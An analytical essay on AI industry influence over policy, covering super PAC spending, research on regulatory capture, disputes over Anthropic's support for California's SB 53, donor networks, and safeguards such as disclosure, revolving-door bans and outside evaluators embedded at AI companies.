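The AI networks are modelled on the crypto super PAC Fairshake, and Andreessen Horowitz has funded both Fairshake and Leading the Future (Duong, 2026, *Big tech and crypto money is flooding the midterm elections*). In 2024 crypto super PACs spent $133 million across 67 seats. About $40 million of that went to the Ohio Senate race, where Sherrod Brown, a Democrat sceptical of the crypto industry, lost. Fairshake took credit for his defeat, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". The super PACs also spent about $10 million each to help two Democrats win Senate seats.

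In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. The crypto industry wanted the law, and about 100 House Democrats voted for it, which fits the theory that members had learned to fear Fairshake. But Trump also supported the bill and his party controlled Congress, so it might have passed without Fairshake's influence, and some Democrats thought stablecoins needed rules. Brown's defeat is also weak evidence of what crypto money can do, because Ohio had voted for Trump by 11 points.

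Crypto super PACs did badly in their second round of election spending. They spent $170.5 million in 2026, including $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White argues that legislators now have much less reason to fear the super PACs.

AI companies were in a weaker position than crypto companies from the start. Crypto donors mostly wanted the same laws, but AI donors disagree, so a politician whom Leading the Future attacks may get more money from Public First than the attack cost. Crypto also attracted little public anger in 2024. By contrast, 70 per cent of Americans oppose having an AI data centre built near them, according to a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center.

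### Did the money fail?

The AI industry's election money mostly failed to determine who sits in Congress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. After the election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although the candidate it had spent the most on lost in June. Leading the Future must now seek preemption from a Democratic Congress.

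If the money pays off later, it will be through legislation. Many candidates whom the networks backed in safe seats will take office in January, and Kalla and Broockman's field experiment showed that congressional officials make more time for donors. OpenAI is worth close to $1 trillion, so if preemption raised its value by 1 per cent, its owners would gain about $10 billion. Leading the Future's $125 million would then repay them as a group if it made preemption 1.25 percentage points more likely.

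Any effect of the money would be easier to see in the details of a bill than in its final vote. For example, members Leading the Future supported might try to remove outside audits while similar members it had ignored voted to keep them. Kovacevich expects a Democratic Congress to work on bipartisan AI regulation whatever the super PACs do, so the money is more likely to affect the terms of a federal law than whether Congress tries to pass one.

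## Is AI policy captured, and by whom?

Companies have clearly influenced AI policy, but the main studies do not show that AI policy as a whole is captured in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because they record what companies say and do to influence officials without establishing what governments would have done without that influence. People who allege capture also disagree about who is responsible. Some blame companies that block or weaken rules, some blame leading developers for seeking rules that burden their rivals, and some blame wealthy donors for filling government with people who fear an AI catastrophe.

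### What experts and news reports can show

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with researchers and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups. They contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy such as lobbying and private dinners in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and selective control of information in 9.

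People can set the policy agenda without lying. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue in the "technical weeds", where they know far more than their critics. An AI ethics researcher complained that police and military uses of AI went unnoticed because attention was on chatbots and image generators.

Yet most of the interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured. Although 15 of the 17 had noticed agenda-setting, that figure does not measure how often it had worked. The interviewees suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven, so even a small group of specialists would struggle to agree on the public interest that a captured policy fails to serve.

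In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for capture much more broadly. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and searched for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none.

This is less damning than it sounds, because the list of mechanisms is very broad. It includes complaining in public about unfair rules ("playing victim") and ignoring copyright law. Breaking a law is odd evidence of having captured it, though weak enforcement might be better evidence. The labels were also hard to apply. Two researchers read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles they had none in common. They settled the differences by discussion, and in one case dropped a label that had treated a partnership between Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion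 of the government.

The choice of articles also affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles that the researchers collected themselves, but in only 3 per cent of the other 75, which all came from Reuters and covered periods around international AI summits and the final talks on the EU's AI Act. Companies lobbied hard during those talks, but news agency reports seldom describe lobbying. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or link any mechanism to an outcome, though they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their list will probably be most useful to investigators deciding where to look.

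### Who shaped the Senate's view of AI?

If agenda-setting is the main route of influence, early congressional hearings are a good place to look for it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses and senators often shared the assumptions that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies had to build it in keeping with American values.

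Some of the witnesses' caution was missing from later discussion. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

Agenda-setting by AI companies is plausible here, but a transcript cannot show where a senator got an idea. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive who said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker used it first, at a hearing in May 2023, and the executive did not testify until September. Both men may have picked up a common phrase, and a senator might also believe in AI's benefits because the evidence is persuasive.

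Industry witnesses at the hearings are also difficult to count. Leach says that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but also that 21 people testified, so industry's share could be 63 or 48 per cent. A witness's employer is also a poor guide to what the witness will ask for. Leach's ten seem to include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, academics with company ties who both wanted strong regulation. Three others ran companies working on synthetic media, and at least two of those sold tools for detecting deepfakes, which stricter rules could help them sell.

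### Does industry supply the facts?

Information capture should leave traces in the documents companies send to regulators. US agencies normally invite public comments before making a rule, and they must consider them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They left out mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, then used language models to extract every source the remaining comments cited.

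Businesses cited less evidence than any other group except individuals. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations had between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses did not stand out for citing themselves. Of the 38 organisations that produced 55 per cent of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

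Companies did not overwhelm regulators with technical literature in these comments. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture, which is fair if the conclusion is limited to the comments. A frontier developer often knows things that nobody has published, so it has nothing to cite. An official who has to take its word is more dependent on the company than one who can check published sources. The most valuable information may also reach officials in private meetings, or never reach them at all. The "business" category also combines frontier developers with all the other companies that commented on AI.

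Tran and colleagues could not test whether the evidence changed anything, because many of the proposals never became rules. Even a comment that an agency acknowledges may not have changed the rule. Tran and colleagues discuss Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that roughly two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies mention comments partly to protect their rules in court.

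### The charge that companies block or dilute rules

Birhane and colleagues describe AI companies and governments as "coalescing forces" that keep regulation weak. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed had a milder version of this concern, and worried more that industry influence would lead to weak rules, or none, than that rules would be excessive.

This accusation is the best supported, because in a few cases documents connect a company's request to a change in the text. Examples are Anthropic's letter on California's SB 1047 and the identical wording that Google and Microsoft proposed for the EU's code of practice. These documents are strong evidence of intent and effect, but they don't settle whether the public lost out. For SB 1047, people's answers will depend on whether they believe the bill would have prevented a disaster or ended the release of open models.

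The companies have also lost some large fights, most obviously when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on enforcing state AI laws. "Captured" may reasonably describe particular clauses, but it is harder to apply to AI policy in general, because the companies still don't have the federal preemption most of them want.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The rival accusation is that leading developers want regulation, and that people with sincere fears about AI are helping them get it. It draws on a theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 paper by the economist Bruce Yandle, who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the bans because they shut down legal competitors for a day. Without the two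 groups having to coordinate, the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers had the money and the motive to keep it in force.

Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, later called his bootleggers-and-Baptists idea a "crude theory", but economists and lawyers have applied it to subjects ranging from antitrust to trade agreements. In AI, the Baptists would be campaigners worried about catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be the developers best able to comply with strict rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how this might happen without a conspiracy. Lawmakers who want to protect the public know they don't understand the technology, so they ask the dominant companies for advice, and those companies have interests of their own.

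A rule benefits a large company if the profit it gains from its rivals' difficulties exceeds its own cost of complying. This is more likely when compliance costs are fixed. Suppose a safety law requires every developer to employ 20 specialists at $400,000 each, or $8 million a year. That is about 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company earning $65 billion, but 40 per cent for a start-up earning $20 million.

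The theory explains who might support a law, but not whether the law is good. A ban on Sunday alcohol sales could have enriched bootleggers and still reduced drunkenness.

### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

The best-known version of this accusation came in October 2025 from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

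Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had prompted the attack, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, the company's chief executive replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that California's SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

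The point about customers answers only half of the charge. It applies to start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models, but Sacks's theory is about rivals, such as start-ups that train competing models. The exemption is a better answer because it covers both kinds of start-up.

The argument resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the cost of computing, and said he wanted rules that left room for open models. Sacks then warned that a federal AI regulator would resemble the state offices that license drivers, and that models would wait for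 approval while China raced ahead. He said he thought frontier AI was too powerful to centralise, and that Amodei considered it "too powerful to distribute".

Kahn sides with Amodei, using an analogy to restaurants. Large chains probably find health rules easier to follow than independent restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and its diners are better off with food inspections. Such a rule might be weakly captured and still be worth keeping.

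Sacks's allies have interests too, since investors in start-ups stand to gain if start-ups avoid regulation. *Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses its title as a name for the tactic of alleging capture to defeat a rule. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some companies' accusations, and cite research on Boston, where talk of regulatory capture helped to legitimise deregulating the taxi and ride-hailing business. An accuser with something to gain can still be right, so the charge needs checking against the laws themselves.

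### Do safety laws protect the largest developers?

The table sets out whom four laws cover and where the main developers stood.

| Law | Treatment of smaller developers | Developers' positions |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train | Elon Musk of xAI backed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic obtained amendments but did not endorse it |
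| California's SB 53 | Heaviest duties begin at $500 million in yearly revenue | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead |
| New York's RAISE Act | Final version begins at $500 million in yearly revenue | Clark of Anthropic criticised the original fines. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Heaviest duties begin at 10^25 training operations, with no revenue threshold | Google opposed the heavier tier. Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied against regulating models |

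Google, Meta and OpenAI fought SB 1047, which is evidence against the theory that strict safety rules benefit the largest developers. Anthropic fits the theory better than its competitors, and The Decoder described it as the only major AI company openly backing SB 53. But in 2024 Anthropic asked California to drop the new regulator that SB 1047 would have created, which a company hoping for a licensing agency to shield it from competition would have wanted to keep.

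SB 53's exemption is slightly narrower than Amodei suggested. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish some basic information about it and report serious incidents, whatever its revenue. Very few small companies could afford to train such a model. Once a company's revenue passes $500 million, it takes on the full duties. If those cost $8 million, as in the earlier example, they would take up 1.6 per cent of its revenue, which would hardly stop it from competing with Anthropic.

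The "regulatory frenzy" is also hard to attribute to one company. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and most dealt with matters such as deepfakes, hiring and chatbots for children rather than frontier safety.

Sacks's argument is stronger when applied to open models. An exempt start-up may still depend on a free model from a company that the law covers. If Meta stopped releasing models because it feared liability for what other people did with them, the start-up would have to pay another company, possibly Anthropic. This was a serious objection to SB 1047, but it is a much weaker objection to SB 53, which creates no such liability.

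The European rules for high-risk uses come closer to what Sacks describes, because they apply to small companies too. In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance, or 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value in total. In a supporting study, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost up to €330,000, which could bankrupt a small firm but would be a minor expense for a multinational.

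But OpenAI, Google and Microsoft lobbied to keep their general-purpose models out of the high-risk category by arguing that the models were not the dangerous part, rather than by warning about catastrophe. This left more of the burden on the often smaller companies that build products with those models. So, at least in effect, large developers have tried to shift regulatory costs onto smaller firms.

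Only three of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews touched on companies using AI rules against competitors. An economist dismissed the idea that regulation would be the main barrier to entry when training a model could cost a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, also accepts that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. Its greater concern is pressure from groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and the healthcare industry. If a regulator banned AI legal advice to protect lawyers' fees, it would be serving a private interest outside the AI industry.

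### Have donors captured AI policy?

A third group of critics says that philanthropists worried about human extinction have placed their own people and ideas in government. They focus mainly on Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that the network was diverting attention from present harms, such as discrimination, to rules that would suit leading AI companies.

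Open Philanthropy gave $55 million in 2019 to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House in 2021 and became head of the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, in 2022. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped to draft President Biden's order on AI, including its requirement that developers report on their most powerful models. RAND confirmed their involvement.

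The same donors funded organisations where some of the Senate hearing witnesses worked. Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley began with Open Philanthropy money, and Helen Toner worked for CSET. Leach sorts these witnesses by employer, so the table of participants lists Russell only as an academic. A count of industry seats would miss this sort of influence.

The reporting rule may well reflect donor influence, because people at a donor-funded institute worked on its text. But nothing here is secret or improper, and the grants don't prove that the donors changed policy. Matheny had worked in the White House before RAND received the 2023 grants, so officials already knew him and may have wanted his advice anyway. The administration had also obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies months before the order.

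President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. The donors' other results are mixed. An affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, which the donors also funded, co-sponsored SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed in weaker forms than their supporters first wanted. If this network had captured AI policy, developers of frontier models would probably face binding federal safety tests by now.

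"Capture" is an awkward word for it in any case. Carpenter and Moss's definition concerns an industry that steers its own regulation, and a foundation is not a regulated industry. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which gives critics a reason to ask about his motives. But he and Tuna have promised to give away most of their wealth, so a higher share price would mostly mean larger donations. (Anthropic's own gift to the Public First network is easier to describe as corporate influence.)

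Donors without a profit motive can still harm the public if they are wrong. Officials who hear mainly from people worried about extinction may neglect discrimination or fraud, just as officials who hear mainly from companies may neglect extinction. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, cited by Tran and colleagues, argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit the companies. The EU's code of practice kept catastrophic risks on the required list while discrimination became optional. The known requests to move discrimination came from Google and Microsoft, although the result looks like an example of concern about extinction displacing other risks.

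Politico reported in December 2023 that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were also helping to fund AI fellows in Congress. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. Funding can matter even if neither kind of fellow follows instructions, because a funder can choose a programme that attracts people who already agree with it. Wei and colleagues did not study donors' influence, and their own study came out of a RAND centre and relied on gifts from RAND's supporters.

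A researcher could test whether donor-funded fellows changed policy by comparing offices that received a fellow with previously similar offices that applied but did not get one. If the offices with fellows later sponsored more bills about catastrophic risk, the fellows probably made a difference.

### How to tell sincere support from self-interest

A company that supports regulation may believe in it, expect to profit from it, or both. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought some companies sincerely wanted to protect the public. Another suspected large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law, so that they would pay nothing extra while competitors had to catch up.

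SB 53 is consistent with both views. Anthropic had already published a safety policy in 2023, so a law requiring one changed little for it. In endorsing the bill, Anthropic said the choice was between governing AI thoughtfully now and reacting later, an argument it could have made out of sincere concern or self-interest.

Evidence is useful only if the two kinds of company would behave differently, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. The odds that a company is sincere, after it does something, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio:

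P(action if sincere) ÷ P(action if self-serving)

A company's support for a bill deserves far more weight as evidence of sincerity when the bill would hurt the company. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company is equally likely to be sincere or self-serving. A sincere company has a 90 per cent chance of endorsing a disclosure law that is cheap to comply with, and a self-serving one has a 60 per cent chance. A sincere company is then only 1.5 times as likely to endorse the law, so an endorsement raises the probability of sincerity from 50 to just 60 per cent. Now suppose the bill would let the government block the company's most profitable model while exempting its smaller rivals. If a sincere company has a 50 per cent chance of endorsing that bill and a self-serving one has a 5 per cent chance, the sincere company is ten times as likely to endorse it, and an endorsement raises the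 probability to 91 per cent. The bill must also have a real chance of passing, because otherwise the company loses nothing by endorsing it.

Consistency over time is another useful sign. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most capable AI models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He may have learned something in between, or the politics may have changed. But OpenAI was a much larger company by then, so if it had wanted licensing to keep out competitors, it would have had more reason to support it than before.

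Private positions are more revealing than public ones. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Researchers could compare a company's speeches with its letters to legislators, its suggested amendments and the positions of the trade associations it pays. Judging by its letter on SB 1047, Anthropic seems to have wanted some regulation but also to limit its own exposure. It asked for less enforcement before any harm had occurred, which would help every developer the bill covered, including Anthropic.

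A company's motives do not settle whether it has captured policy. A company can talk a government into a bad rule out of honest fear, or support a good rule only for profit, as Twist Bioscience may be doing when it asks for mandatory screening of DNA orders.

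## Which safeguards against capture work?

The two safeguards with the best evidence are public attention and inspectors whom the industry neither chooses nor pays. Disclosure helps outsiders detect influence but seldom stops it. Cooling-off periods slow the movement of staff between government and industry, with some loss of expertise. Much of this evidence comes from banking, pollution control and electricity, so it is only a rough guide to weapons, vaccines and AI.

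### Disclosure

Disclosure discourages favours that would look bad in public and gives critics the facts to challenge a decision. US filings show what an organisation spends but not which officials its lobbyists meet. Under Canada's federal rules, a lobbyist who arranges a call or meeting with a minister, member of parliament or senior official must report the official's name, the date and the subject by the middle of the next month, but not what the lobbying cost. The EU requires some disclosure of both, through the Commission's published meetings and registrants' yearly cost estimates.

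Meeting records are more useful than spending totals for detecting capture, because Corporate Europe Observatory could use them to work out industry's share of the Commission's AI meetings. But the most revealing evidence on AI came from documents, such as Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 and the lobbying papers that European governments released. Requiring officials to publish the written proposals they receive would probably expose more than another register of meetings.

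Stricter rules can also drive lobbying out of public view. The political scientist Timothy LaPira estimated in 2013 that Washington had about one unregistered lobbyist for every registered one. The added paperwork is also a bigger burden for a small charity than for Meta.

### Cooling-off periods

Former US senators must wait two years before lobbying Congress, and former House members one year. Canada bars former ministers, members of parliament and senior officials from lobbying for five years. These bans work because an official's contacts lose value as old colleagues leave. If the contacts lose a quarter of their value each year, a one-year ban removes 25 per cent of their total value to an employer, a two-year ban 44 per cent and a five-year ban 76 per cent.

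Some officials appear to accept lower pay to avoid post-employment bans. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao studied a one-year US restriction that applies only to federal employees whose basic pay exceeds a threshold, and found that salaries bunched just below that threshold. They estimated that in agencies with broad regulatory powers, about a third of regulators gave up roughly 5 per cent of their potential pay to stay exempt.

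US bans on lobbying by former officials mainly cover contact with former colleagues, so an ex-official can still advise the lobbyists who make that contact. Tom Daschle, a former Democratic Senate leader, advised law firms' clients for more than a decade before he registered as a lobbyist in 2016.

Revolving-door bans can also deter people from public service. Marc Law and Cheryl Long found that utility commissioners in US states with such laws were less likely to take private-sector jobs afterwards, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. Raymond Fisman and colleagues found that fewer new candidates ran for state legislatures once the laws applied to legislators. Warhead physicists and AI researchers have few possible employers, so a long ban could force them to change careers. The government would lose fewer recruits if it barred them only from working on the contract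 or model they oversaw.

### Shutting an industry out

The WHO's tobacco treaty, in force since 2005, goes much further. Article 5.3 obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Under guidelines from 2008, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and should refuse partnerships with the industry and any draft laws it offers.

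Article 5.3 of the WHO tobacco treaty gives officials a reason to refuse meetings and campaigners a standard to cite, but Gary Fooks and colleagues found in 2017 that governments had applied it unevenly. The Philippines made it a rule for government employees in 2010. In 2022, a law there moved control of vaping products from the drug regulator to the trade department and lowered the buying age from 21 to 18, although the health department had urged a veto. Nobody has isolated the article's effect on smoking. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2019) found no significant change in the worldwide trend in cigarette consumption after countries adopted the treaty as a whole.

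The guidelines are based on the premise of a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry and public health. That premise does not hold for vaccine makers, whose products save lives. Governments also need manufacturers' help to plan vaccine production and developers' help to examine unreleased AI models, whereas they can tax cigarettes without help from tobacco companies. The WHO's 2016 rules on outside organisations reflect this difference by barring it from engaging with tobacco companies and arms makers but letting it work with drug companies under conditions.

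Governments could still exclude companies from decisions that fall outside their expertise. Emergent knew more than anyone about making its anthrax vaccine and how long the doses would keep, but it had no special knowledge of how many cities terrorists might attack, which was the basis for deciding how many doses to buy.

### Experts outside the industry

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it its own technical advisers, and stopped funding it in 1995. The office produced about 750 studies and cost around $20 million a year by the end. In 1981 it found serious drawbacks in every way of basing the MX missile that it examined. In 1984 it published a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defence secretary, judged the prospect of a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles too remote to be a basis for national policy. The Pentagon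 wanted the paper withdrawn, but the office had outside experts review it and stood by it.

Independent experts can give legislators a second opinion on a contractor's claims, but legislators may ignore it, as Congress did when it kept funding President Reagan's missile defence programme. The experts also depend on politicians for funding, including those their advice annoys.

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 with an initial £100 million, tests frontier models itself, so ministers don't have to rely only on what developers report. It has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. But the government set it up without legal power to demand access to models. It also needs staff with experience of frontier models, such as its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

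Wei and colleagues recommend building expertise in civil society as well as in government, with funding that does not come from industry. California's utility regulator already does something similar by reimbursing consumer groups that contribute substantially to a decision. The scheme covers the cost that, in Olson's account, keeps large groups from organising. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller (2014) studied publicly funded consumer advocates in US electricity regulation and found that regulators were tougher on utilities where an advocate existed. Consumers ultimately pay for California's scheme through their bills, and a regulator that decides who gets paid may favour groups that don't challenge it.

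### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, citing bank supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. The first team comes from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can still require redactions in agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them.

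OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise that month. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower than Altman had suggested. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher complaining that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

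The table compares three of these arrangements with bank supervision. Apollo's terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The examiners' powers come from the bank-law scholar Julie Andersen Hill's comments to CNBC, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026) summarises in Chinese.

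| | Access | Limits on publication | Power over the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access similar to the company's own risk teams | Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories | None |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | None |
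| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on internal-only models | None |
| Resident examiners at a large US bank | Internal systems and staff | The law keeps most findings secret | Can stop a line of business, limit growth, force out managers or, in extreme cases, close the bank |

Hill said that if a company picks its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department. That fairly describes evaluators' powers, but they can publish, which bank examiners mostly cannot. In November METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on one point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says they had plausibly already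 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers could not check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which helps only if the committee acts on them.

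Critics also question the evaluators' independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which could be a source of cultural capture. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that others attack some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk. The concern about Goodfire is more commercial. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment resembles contract work.

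Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator who needs to be invited back still has a reason to go easy on the company. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much such incentives matter. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as just within the limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

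AI companies could copy the central fund and the rechecks now. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can assess a frontier model and companies want to vet anyone who sees their secrets. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. Drawing on finance, Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...* that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

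### Can bank examiners be captured too?

Bank examiners reduce risky lending. In 1983 a US regulator of savings banks moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its examiners did not go. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that the savings banks overseen by that office then took more risks and failed at greater cost than similar ones elsewhere. The banks' behaviour had not prompted the move, so the loss of examiners is the most likely cause.

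Examiners who spend years with one bank may start to see things its way. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), unlike other federal regulators, did not require case managers for large banks to change banks every few years. Some examiners also said that managers had changed the examiners' conclusions without consulting them. The FDIC rejected a rotation rule and said its case managers were themselves a defence against capture. GAO repeated its concern in June 2026, according to Sanneh's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture': GAO* (2026).

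Another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), was just as reluctant, agreeing with only one of nine recommendations on capture and disagreeing with five (regreport.info, *Over objections by bank regulator, GAO makes nine recommendations*, 2019). One weakness was that examiners did not have to record the talks with banks that led to major decisions. In September 2026 the head of the agency limited how many days examiners may spend at banks (Sanneh, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*, 2026). Less time on site might weaken friendships between examiners and bankers, but examiners will also see less, and the limit is part of a drive to narrow supervision.

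Regulators can be lenient out of concern for the local economy, as well as from friendship or hopes of a job. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) studied US banks that federal and state regulators take turns examining. Federal regulators downgraded a bank's rating almost twice as often as state regulators did. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to state regulators' concern for the local economy and found no support for the revolving door as a cause. AI evaluators have no local economy to protect, but a government that depends on its AI companies for growth might have a similar reason to be lenient.

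### Public attention

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business usually wins when voters don't care about an issue and loses more often when they do. He compared corporate rules in several European countries and Japan. Managers mostly got the rules they wanted on hostile takeovers, a technical subject that politicians left to them. They had less control over executive pay once it angered the public.

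Comparing obscure issues with prominent ones can't show whether public attention limits companies' influence, because companies might fight harder over the obscure ones. Patrick Balles, Ulrich Matter and Alois Stutzer found a better test in US House votes from 2005 to 2014. When disasters and other events filled the news, members became more likely to side with interest groups that had given them money and against their own constituents. Since these events had nothing to do with the bills, the lack of attention probably caused the change.

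The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a ban on state AI laws fits this pattern. But public attention doesn't last, and it can also help an industry. Fear of anthrax after the 2001 attacks created much of the market for Emergent's vaccine. Attention to nuclear war or a pandemic may also peak only after the disaster. Laws that make companies report smaller failures, as California's SB 53 does, could draw some attention earlier if the state publishes enough for journalists to use.

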